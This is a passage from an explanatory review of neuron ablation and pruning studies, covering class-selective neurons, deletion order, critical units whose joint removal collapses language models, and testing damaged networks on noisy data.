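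Removing a single feature map from that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the maps, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The worst of 365 class results will always look bad to some extent, so Zhou and colleagues compared real neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, zeroed one of the resulting coordinates and rotated back. They picked out the worst-hit class in the same way, but these ablations did less damage to it than removing real neurons did, so the specialisation is a property of the neurons themselves.

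More selective feature maps mattered less for overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more for accuracy on the worst-hit class. A model trained on selectivity scores from three networks predicted which class each neuron mattered to most in two other networks with 38% accuracy, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights was related to both overall damage and damage to the worst-hit class. Removing groups of neurons could reduce accuracy on a class almost to zero. Removing the five that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

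The bed unit's importance therefore depends on the mix of classes in the test. On a test split equally between youth hostels and bedrooms, removing it would lower accuracy by 19 points, nearly a hundred times the drop on the full set.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet with batch normalisation or with extra dropout. Batch normalisation reduced the damage that removing one neuron did to the worst-affected class and left overall accuracy about the same. Dropping half the feature maps in the last convolutional layer during training reduced the damage much more, but it lowered accuracy by 2%. It also partly moved the specialisation to the layer before, where neurons became more important to single classes.

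Later work has mostly upheld the finding about overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that two other groups replicated it for single neurons, but that one of them, Amjad and colleagues, found selectivity could be beneficial when they removed neurons in groups. This would happen if several neurons select for the same class, because each can then make up for the loss of another. The evidence from language models is mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing the more selective neurons did more harm.

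Ranadive and colleagues removed growing numbers of feature maps from a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, either at random or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle parts of the network, random removal did more damage at every stage of training, while in the last part, removing the most selective feature maps did more. In most of the early and middle layers, removing selective feature maps was more harmful during the first few epochs, when average selectivity peaked, than later on. The researchers suggest that many selective neurons in a trained network are left over from when the network depended on them.

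### Changing selectivity during training

All these comparisons examine selectivity without manipulating it. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out two limits of studying selectivity by ablation. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how the network performs without something it learned to use, but not whether it needed to learn it. Ablation can also make a vital property look useless when the network has redundancy.

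They manipulated selectivity directly by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α × S

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. S is the class selectivity of the hidden neurons, averaged first within each layer and then across layers. Since training minimises the loss, a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

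Their main test used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, down to about 25% at α = 5. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but they could cut it by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy.

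Penalising selectivity in individual neurons could leave the same selectivity spread across combinations of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity and not just spread it across neurons.

The benefit may not extend to larger problems. Ranadive and colleagues found that penalising selectivity from the start of training made their ImageNet classifier perform significantly worse, while starting the penalty at epoch 5 had little effect. On Tiny ImageNet, Leavitt and Morcos got similar results whether they applied the penalty at full strength from the start or phased it in. Both sets of experiments indicate that a network can do without much of its selectivity late in training, but their results conflict on whether it can do so early.

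### Selectivity and noisy images

In a companion paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of network on a version of Tiny ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 13.5% with no selectivity term and 17% at α = −2. Accuracy improved on all 15 kinds of corruption. In a 50-layer network it improved on 14 of 15, and in the CIFAR-10 network on 14 of 19.

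Better accuracy on clean images can't account for the whole gain on corrupted images. In the earlier experiments, no penalty raised clean accuracy above 53.60%, so it rose by at most about 2 points, or 4% of its starting value. Corrupted accuracy rose by 3.5 points, or 26% of its starting value. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy rose from about 0.26 to 0.32 or more, though these ratios are approximate because the two test sets use different photographs. The gain is still modest in practice, since a network that scores 17% gets about five out of six corrupted images wrong.

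Adversarial attacks had the opposite effect. Leavitt and Morcos tested a one-step attack and one that takes many small steps. Networks with better clean accuracy still did better under very weak attacks, but the more selective networks did better as the attacks grew stronger. Training on adversarially altered images also made neurons more selective, while training on randomly altered images made them less selective.

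They explain this by how evenly the neurons respond to changes in the image. For each neuron, they computed the gradient of its activity with respect to the pixels, which measures how much a small change to the image can alter that activity. In selective networks, the size of this gradient varied more from image to image and from neuron to neuron. In less selective networks, neurons were more uniformly sensitive, so an attacker could reliably alter the activity of many at once. A small change to the image could also change these networks' output more.

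They then counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer's activity. Less selective networks used more directions in their early layers, and altering an image changed their activity along more directions, especially when the alteration was an attack. Random corruption isn't targeted at the directions that affect the answer, as an attack can be. Spreading its effect across many neurons may therefore dilute it, much as independent errors average out in the calculation of the effective neuron count.

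The explanation fits the adversarial results better than the corruption results. Neurons in less selective networks were more sensitive to small changes on average, which alone would suggest that these networks cope worse with every kind of noise. If corruption falls mostly on harmless directions, that would resolve the discrepancy, but Leavitt and Morcos did not vary the number of directions separately from selectivity. They also found no effect on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

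### Neurons and networks

The selectivity penalty changes the training objective and acts on every hidden neuron throughout training, so the gain on corrupted images can't be attributed to particular neurons. Deleting selective neurons from a trained network is a different intervention, because the later layers' weights have already been fitted to those neurons' outputs. The experiments don't show whether deletion would help or harm accuracy on noisy images, because none of them removed neurons and then tested the network on corrupted images.

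A relationship found between networks can reverse when comparing neurons within a network. Among CIFAR-10 networks, those with batch normalisation had less selective neurons and suffered less from ablation. Within the CIFAR-10 networks, however, removing the less selective feature maps did more harm. One possible explanation is that removing a neuron that responds to many classes affects many predictions, but in a network full of such neurons, others hold overlapping information. Batch normalisation also changes much besides selectivity, so it may improve tolerance to ablation in another way.

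The area under the ablation curve is also a property of a whole network. Its correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy makes it useful for choosing between networks, but it doesn't show which neurons to keep.

### Does tolerance of ablation predict generalisation?

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, although they removed single weights instead of neurons. They trained 324 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in width, depth, dropout rate, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each network, they found the smallest share of weights it could keep, without retraining, and without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They compared this share with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

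Removing the smallest weights first gave a rank correlation of 0.65, and removing weights at random gave 0.58. Both are Kendall correlations, which tend to be lower than Spearman correlations such as the 0.914. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.914 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.75, so the two studies' results are closer than they look.

Most of the relationship came from a single source, as a breakdown by training setting shows. Each figure compares networks that differ only in the setting named:

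| Setting varied | Smallest weights removed first | Weights removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The four values other than dropout's average about 0.10 in both columns. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing and also reduces overfitting, so it would make tolerance and generalisation correlate even if tolerance had no effect on generalisation. Kuhn and colleagues ran a statistical test for a direct causal link and found only weak evidence of one. A measure based on how far training examples lie from the decision boundary did better, with an overall correlation of 0.81.

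Width could create a similar correlation, because wider networks usually generalise better and have more redundancy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports an experiment that kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer of a wide network and set the rest to zero. As the number of neurons kept, w, increased, test error approached that of an ensemble of wide networks. The difference shrank in proportion to 1/√w, so keeping a quarter as many neurons doubles it. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (Dhayalkar, 2025) makes a related theoretical argument that the number of smaller networks inside a large one that generalise well grows exponentially with width. In the CIFAR-10 results above, though, width alone produced only a weak correlation.

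Comparing one network at different points in its training avoids differences of width or design. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. At several points in training, Salah and Yevick dropped neurons at random and measured test accuracy. After 1,000 epochs, when the network had begun to generalise, even light dropout affected its accuracy. After about 1,500 epochs, accuracy barely changed with up to 20% dropout and did not fall substantially until about 50%.

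This agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but it reveals little about the memorising stage, because test accuracy was near zero for about the first 500 epochs with or without dropout, and ablation had nothing to reduce. Training accuracy, which Morcos and colleagues used, would have shown whether the memorised answers were fragile. Networks that generalise also differ in how well they tolerate ablation. Sager and colleagues compared two modular-addition networks that both scored above 90% when intact, and found that the one with more evenly distributed work survived random, ranked and worst-first deletion better.

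Training on more data usually improves a network's generalisation, but it can make the network perform worse when many of its neurons are removed. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained digit classifiers on between 10,000 and 60,000 examples and then silenced a random share of their hidden neurons during testing. Among networks trained with 10% dropout, those trained on more data had lower test loss until about 60% of neurons were silenced, beyond which they had higher loss.

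The reversal appeared in the loss but not in accuracy, which fell towards the 10% expected from guessing and hardly depended on the amount of data. Loss penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, so networks trained on more data were probably more confident in their wrong answers. Stronger dropout in training changed the point at which the reversal occurred. With 70% of neurons silent, more data raised the loss of networks trained with less than about 25% dropout and lowered it for those with between 25% and 70%. A loss-based summary of the whole ablation curve would therefore combine results from light and heavy damage, even though the same networks rank in opposite orders under the two.

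## Deleting neurons in rank order

Random deletion measures how well a network performs after losing typical neurons. Deleting neurons in order, starting from one end of a ranking, shows whether the ranking is related to the neurons' importance. It can also reverse which of two networks appears more robust. Sager and colleagues, for example, trained pairs of networks that use the same method of calculation but distribute it differently across their neurons, then deleted neurons in five different orders.

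### Two networks with the same method

The main task was addition modulo 31, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on 60% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. They measured and deleted neurons only in the first hidden layer.

Ordinary training gave this layer an effective neuron count of about 154. Around 84 of the 256 neurons ended up with outgoing weights less than a tenth as long as the layer's average, so they contributed almost nothing. The team suspected that these neurons had received too weak a learning signal. The learning signal for a neuron is the gradient of its incoming weights, and its length measures how strongly the training examples push those weights to change. To test the idea, they gave every neuron a signal of the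 same strength. If g is a neuron's gradient, ‖g‖ its length and m the average length in the layer, the replacement is

new gradient = (g / ‖g‖) × ((1 − β)‖g‖ + βm)

The first factor keeps the direction of the gradient and the second sets its length. Training is ordinary when β = 0, and every gradient has length m when β = 1. For example, if two neurons have gradients of length 1 and 3, then m is 2. Setting β = 0.5 changes the lengths to 1.5 and 2.5, and setting β = 1 changes both to 2.

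Full equalisation raised the effective count to 254. The effect depends on weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In these networks the decay is added to the gradient before Adam, the optimiser, rescales the sum according to the recent size of each weight's gradients. Because of this rescaling, the gradient's absolute size hardly matters, but its size relative to the decay does. Where the gradient is weak, decay outweighs it and the neuron's weights shrink. Two controls support this explanation. Adjusting only each neuron's decay, with the gradients unchanged, also gave an effective count of about 254. Equalising the gradients while scaling each neuron's decay by the same factor as its gradient left the count at about 147.

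Both networks represent each number as a set of angles and add the angles. A trigonometric formula of this kind, fitted to either network's outputs on the training pairs, gave the right answer for every held-out pair. The networks differed slightly in test accuracy, with 99.8% for the concentrated network and 97.6% for the spread-out one, and the spread-out network relied on a wider range of frequencies in its angles.

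### Five orders of deletion

Sager and colleagues deleted neurons without retraining and measured accuracy on the held-out pairs. The values below are areas under the curves of accuracy against the percentage of neurons deleted, from 0% to 80%, scaled so that perfect accuracy throughout would give 1.

| Order of deletion | Measure | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Area under curve | 0.674 | 0.770 |
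| Largest outgoing weights first | Area under curve | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging first | Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share deleted with accuracy still at least 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Least damaging first | Neurons deleted with accuracy still at least 90% | 191 | 160 |

The spread-out network does better under random deletion, and its lead grows from about 0.10 to 0.25 when the neurons with the largest weights are deleted first, because the concentrated network depends most on those neurons. The third order deletes whichever remaining neuron causes the largest drop in accuracy at each step, and the spread-out network again stays accurate longer.

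Deleting the smallest weights first reverses the result. The concentrated network can lose about 159 neurons and stay at 90% accuracy, because it barely used the first 84 or so. The spread-out network has no such barely used neurons and can lose only about 51. Part of this difference arises because the spread-out network starts two points closer to the 90% threshold. But the reversal also holds with 2,048 neurons in the layer, where both networks start at 99.8%. Smallest-first deletion down to 95% accuracy then leaves 143 neurons in the concentrated network and 1,692 in the spread-out one.

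Which network looks more robust therefore depends on the order of deletion. An engineer worried about random hardware faults would prefer the spread-out network, while one who wanted to shrink a network would prefer the concentrated one. A claim that a network "tolerates the loss of 60% of its neurons" means little unless the reader knows which neurons were deleted.

The ranking is also less informative in the spread-out network. Deleting its smallest weights first gives an area of 0.718, worse than the 0.770 for random deletion. The two averages come from separate sets of runs, but random deletion gave 0.77 or 0.78 in every set. When all the weights are nearly the same length, small differences in length are a poor guide to which neurons the calculation depends on. Choosing neurons by how much damage their deletion causes allows 160 deletions instead of 51.

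For the same reason, a high effective count doesn't mean that a network needs all those neurons. Sager and colleagues also trained a network with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Its effective count was about 238, but deleting the least damaging neurons first could shrink the network to 61 neurons at 90% accuracy. The concentrated network, which had a much lower effective count, could shrink to 59.

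To check whether evenness itself protects against deletion, the team kept the ordinary gradients but reset the lengths of the outgoing weights after every training step. Holding the effective count at about 253 gave an area of 0.777 under random deletion, the same as for equalised networks in that experiment. At a count of about 205, the area was only 0.675, barely above the 0.669 of ordinary networks with a count of 153. Evenness isn't the only factor, since networks with batch normalisation had an effective count of about 207 but an area of 0.805, higher than that of equalised networks without it.

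Spreading the work across neurons also helped on other tasks. On a task that required combining two rearrangements of five objects, equalisation raised the area under the largest-first deletion curve from 0.149 to 0.468. In a transformer with 4,096 feed-forward neurons, it raised the area from 0.580 to 0.941. The effect was smaller in a 30-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, where balancing the weight decay of each neuron raised tolerance of random deletion from 0.422 to 0.489. Sager and colleagues claim robustness only to neuron deletion, and none of these results concerns noisy inputs.

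### Spare neurons and new tasks

A neuron that can be removed without harming performance may still be useful later. Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned addition, trained them further on a new operation and counted the epochs needed to reach 90% test accuracy. One was a version of the concentrated network without its 75 to 96 nearly unused neurons, which still had 99.6% accuracy on addition.

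| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, spare neurons removed | Spread out | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

The concentrated network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the spread-out one, which learned it no faster than a new network. Removing the spare neurons eliminated about two thirds of the advantage. Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently, so the network needs new hidden features, and the spare neurons can supply them without disturbing the old ones. The task a + b + 7 only requires relabelling the outputs, and the spare neurons made no difference to it. Multiplication relies on entirely different features, and every network trained on addition learned it more slowly than a new one.

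These neurons would rank last by outgoing weight and by measured importance, yet they strongly affected what the network could learn next. Testing on the original task could not have shown this. The advantage depends on the new task being related to the old one in a particular way, and the evidence comes from small networks doing arithmetic.

### Earlier comparisons of top and bottom

Sager and colleagues ranked neurons within a single layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that ranking a whole network at once can give misleading results. They scored each neuron by its mutual information with the class, which measures how much knowing whether the neuron is active reduces uncertainty about the right answer. They then deleted neurons from either end of the ranking in small image classifiers and averaged the results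 over at least 35 copies of each classifier.

In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the neurons were first ranked across both layers together. Deleting the least informative neurons did more harm than deleting neurons at random, which suggests that informative neurons are detrimental. When each layer was ranked separately, the pattern generally reversed. Deleting the least informative neurons did less harm than random deletion, and deleting the most informative did more.

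First-layer neurons detect general features that individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds its class-specific features from them. Ranking neurons from all layers together therefore places most of the first layer at the bottom. In networks trained with dropout, deleting from the bottom removed almost only first-layer neurons, and accuracy collapsed as the number of deletions approached 100. Amjad and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox also explains much of the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. The relationship within layers was weaker in networks that used batch normalisation or a sigmoid activation function.

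Informative neurons can also be dispensable. In the second layer of a clothing classifier, Amjad and colleagues could delete the 50 lowest-ranked neurons out of 100 with negligible effect, although most neurons in such layers carried plenty of information about the class. The deleted neurons were probably redundant, which scoring each neuron separately can't detect. Separate scoring can also rank essential neurons last. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, each neuron alone may carry no information about the class, even though the pair determines it.

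*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) found a very large difference between deleting neurons from the top of a ranking and deleting them from the bottom. The researchers trained three translation models on separate portions of the same data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They assumed that independently trained models would all learn the features that matter most. The models were LSTMs, a recurrent design that predates transformers, and each neuron was a coordinate of a hidden state.

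Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. When neurons were ranked by variance instead, deleting the top ones lowered BLEU less, and the two rankings shared fewer than 10% of their top 50 neurons. These results are consistent with the variance bound, which doesn't imply that a highly variable neuron is important.

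Neurons at the bottom of a ranking may still contain useful information. Dalvi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the part of speech of English words from the translation model's neurons, and ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. The classifier was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top tenth left on, and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. When they retrained it on each tenth alone, accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth. The bottom tenth therefore contained much of the information, but the original classifier had not been using it.

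### Pruning language models built for one task

Larger and newer models show a similar contrast between the ends of a ranking. In April 2026, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, two specialised for mathematics and two for writing code, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. They recorded the average absolute activity of each feed-forward neuron on prompts from the model's speciality and on "distractor" prompts, which were general questions and everyday conversation. A neuron's score was

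score = (mean activity on speciality − mean activity on distractors) / standard deviation

The lowest-ranked neurons respond more to distractors, but they aren't necessarily inactive. If their standard deviations are equal, a neuron with an average activity of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on mathematics. The researchers removed the same share of neurons from every layer and tested the models on school mathematics problems or short programming tasks.

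This table shows the percentage of correct answers after pruning from the bottom of the ranking:

| Model | Intact | 10% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

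Random pruning did more damage than pruning from the bottom in every model and at every level, across two random draws. Pruning from the top was far worse. The models nearly failed with about 5% of neurons removed and lost all accuracy at around 10%. Pruning the same share from the bottom lowered the 7B mathematics model's score by only 2.3 points, but removing the lowest-ranked 5% cut the small code model's score from 62.8% to 47.6%.

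Pruning also made the models repeat themselves endlessly instead of stopping. Intact models did this in fewer than 1% of their answers. With the lowest-ranked 35% of neurons removed, the rate was 99.6% for the 7B mathematics model, 58.5% for the 1.5B mathematics model, 13% for the 7B code model and 92% for the 1.5B code model. Measuring accuracy alone can miss this problem. With 30% removed, the 7B mathematics model looped in 99.7% of its answers but still got 68.7% of the problems right, because it usually finished its solution before the repetition began.

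Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the speciality) recovered much of the lost performance, and at 35% pruning it reduced looping to 18% or less in all four models. Siam and colleagues compared the results with intact models that had not been fine-tuned, so some of the gain could come from training on similar problems. This effect seems minor for the mathematics models, since fine-tuning hardly changed their scores after 5% pruning. After fine-tuning, the small code model scored higher at 15% pruning than at 5%, but a difference of four problems out of 164 in a single run is too small to mean much.

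The ranking depends on the chosen speciality. When the team removed top-ranked neurons, the models' responses to distractor prompts stayed relatively close in meaning to those of the intact models, even though accuracy on the speciality was near zero. Removing bottom-ranked neurons changed the responses to distractors most. Similarity of meaning is only a rough test of whether an answer is still good, but the pattern suggests that the top 10% did not simply contain a few neurons that the model needs for everything.

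### When a handful of units fail together

A ranking scores each neuron separately, but deleting several can do much more damage than the sum of their individual effects. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, saw this in a digit classifier with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 neurons. Deleting one neuron lowered accuracy by about 1 to 44.5 percentage points, and deleting a pair tended to lower it by more than the two single deletions combined.

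Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found an extreme case of this in language models. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked every unit by how much its activity changed on average. They set the top-ranked units to zero one at a time until perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

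Zeroing between 3 and 45 units pushed each of the 21 models tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, past this threshold. Three units were enough in the 72-billion-parameter model, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,000. Three large models scored zero on all seven benchmarks afterwards. In one 32-billion-parameter model, however, zeroing 45 units raised perplexity only from 7 to 101.

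For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units:

| Units set to zero | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Any one of the four units would look unimportant if tested alone, and so would most of the pairs. A threshold could produce this pattern. For example, if each unit adds 5 to a total and the next layer works normally when the total is at least 4, removing any three units does no harm, but removing all four leaves a total of zero. This explanation fits only roughly, because removing three units did cause mild damage, and the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

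Most of the critical units are output coordinates of feed-forward layers, not hidden neurons. In the 3B Llama model, silencing the ten highest-ranked hidden neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5. Silencing 1,000 raised it to 498, which was still far less damage than zeroing four output coordinates caused.

The replacement value may also matter, as it did when Sun and colleagues zeroed huge, nearly constant hidden-state values. Qin and colleagues set their units to zero, so the collapse may come partly from removing a constant that later layers depend on, rather than from losing information about the text. They repeated the test at higher numerical precision and got almost the same perplexities, which rules out rounding errors but not this explanation.

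Models that process both images and text can collapse in the same way. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested two such models with about 7 billion parameters each. In LLaVA-1.5, they ranked units by activity alone and masked the gate signals of feed-forward neurons, which silences the neurons completely. Masking five of about 350,000 neurons made the model output only end-of-text markers. Masking four output coordinates also caused a collapse. Masking the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

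The second model, InstructBLIP, was much more robust, collapsing only after it lost between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the type of object in the pictures. The method may explain some of this difference, because Lu and colleagues ranked InstructBLIP's neurons by activity multiplied by gradient. Activity also seems to predict a neuron's importance better in some models than in others. Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 of the most active units in three language models with about 70 billion parameters and saw only modest rises in perplexity.

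How sudden the failure looks depends on the measure. As Lu and colleagues masked the first four neurons in LLaVA, perplexity stayed stable, but a score for how well the text matched the picture fell from 31 to 21. They treat scores below 22 as no better than a random pairing of text and picture. Masking the fifth neuron then increased perplexity by a factor of several thousand.

The location of the masked units also mattered. The researchers had to mask 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA's image-processing component before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the text remained fluent. The model was therefore most vulnerable in its language component, even when describing pictures.

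### The middle of the ranking

These experiments delete neurons from one end of a ranking or at random, but never only from the middle, so the middle's role has to be inferred. The simplest way is to treat random deletion as an average of the top, middle and bottom. Suppose that deleting a random third of a layer lowers accuracy by 10 points, the top third by 25 and the bottom third by 1. If the effects were additive, the losses from the three ranked thirds would total 30 points, leaving 4 for the middle. But the results for pairs of neurons and for critical units show that effects often aren't additive, so this method is reliable only for light damage.

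Deleting the lowest-ranked neurons first gives better evidence about the middle of the ranking. In Sager and colleagues' concentrated network, accuracy stayed at 90% or more after the lowest 62% of neurons were deleted. That includes nearly all of the middle third, so the middle was largely dispensable as long as the top remained. The spread-out network's accuracy fell below 90% soon after it lost its lowest 20%, well before deletion reached the middle. Neurons at the same position in the same kind of ranking can therefore differ in importance between two networks that perform the same calculation.

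Middle-ranked neurons that seem dispensable may serve as a backup. In one of Amjad and colleagues' photograph classifiers, the 100 most informative neurons in a layer of 500 were enough for full accuracy. But when the team deleted neurons starting with the most informative, they had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify at all. The neurons ranked from about 101 to 250 were therefore unnecessary while the top 100 were present, but could support some classification without them. A test that deleted only the middle-ranked neurons would probably have missed this.

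The later part of a deletion curve is harder to interpret. In the 7B mathematics model that Siam and colleagues pruned, removing the lowest 10% of neurons lowered its score by 2.3 points, while extending the cut from 25% to 35% lowered it by another 25 points. The neurons in that second band may be more important, or the model may have had less capacity left to compensate for their loss. Removing the same band from an intact model would distinguish between these explanations.

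Deleting neurons from either end of a ranking sometimes does more damage than deleting the same number at random. This happened in Sager and colleagues' spread-out network, and in the second layer of the clothing classifier when Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by a measure of class selectivity. The middle might be less important than either end, or the ranking might group similar neurons together, so that deleting from either end removes every neuron of one kind while random deletion leaves some of each. For example, if a selectivity ranking put all the neurons that recognise shoes at the top, deleting from the bottom would first remove the ability to recognise everything else. Comparing the damage from deleting only the middle band with the damage from deleting an equally large random sample would show which explanation is right.

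## Testing damaged networks on shifted and noisy data

To find out whether the neurons that matter most for a task also carry its robustness, an experimenter has to test each damaged network twice, once on clean, familiar inputs and once on noisy or shifted ones. Suppose a ten-class image classifier scores 90% on clean images and 70% on noisy copies. The experimenter removes three sets of neurons in turn, all the same size, and gets these made-up results:

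| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Noise gap | Noisy ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.78 |
| Set A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Set B | 89% | 50% | 39 points | 0.56 |
| Random set | 88% | 68% | 20 points | 0.77 |

Set A matters most for the task, since removing it lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Accuracy on noisy images also falls by ten points, so A has no special role in robustness to noise. Removing set B lowers clean accuracy even less than removing the random set does, but it lowers accuracy on noisy images by 20 points and widens the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 20 to 39 points. The network therefore relies on B for robustness to noise, but an engineer who pruned neurons by their effect on clean accuracy would remove B first.

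The random set shows how much damage comes from losing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. The experimenter needs several random sets to see how much the gap varies between them. If their gaps ranged from 15 to 40 points, B's 39-point gap would be unremarkable. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the ranked ones, since ablation often does more harm in early layers.

Heavy damage can shrink the gap between clean and noisy accuracy, because noisy accuracy can't fall much below the 10% expected from guessing. If removing a larger set of neurons left accuracy at 30% on clean images and 12% on noisy ones, the gap would be only 18 points. Comparing sets whose removal lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount avoids most of this problem.

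### Removing the neurons behind confident answers

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, removed neurons from the top of a ranking and found that accuracy rose. They suspected that some of the neurons behind a model's most confident answers encode shortcuts that worked on earlier data but fail on a new task. For a question q, let M(q) be the highest score that the model gives to any possible next token. The score of neuron n is

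score(n) = average over questions of w × ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αw)/∂w dα

Here w stands for the neuron's gate weights, and α scales them from zero to full strength. The integral adds up the effect on M of each small increase in strength. Computed exactly, it equals the amount by which M would fall if the gate weights were set to zero, which would make the neuron's output zero because SiLU(0) = 0. The score therefore estimates how ablating the neuron would change the model's confidence in its top answer, whether or not that answer is right, so computing it doesn't require the correct answers.

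The next step requires correct answers. Ali and colleagues took one layer at a time, removed the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of its neurons, and measured accuracy. They kept the combination of layer and fraction that scored best. For a model with 32 layers, this means choosing among 256 combinations. They used the same ten questions to score the neurons and to run this search.

These are the percentages of correct answers on the test sets for Llama-2-7B-chat:

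| Task | Intact | Random neurons removed | Top-ranked neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 44.90 | 44.10 | 49.68 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 88.63 | 88.65 | 93.54 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 70.52 | 70.51 | 78.12 |
| Balanced COPA (cause and effect) | 70.80 | 66.00 | 74.40 |
| XNLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 63.11 | 63.22 | 63.78 |

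Selective pruning improved three newer models on all six tasks, by 0.6 to 10.3 points, while random pruning changed their accuracy by at most 0.04 points. The gains must therefore depend on which neurons are removed. This control may still be too weak, because Ali and colleagues do not say whether they ran the same search over layers and pruning fractions for random pruning.

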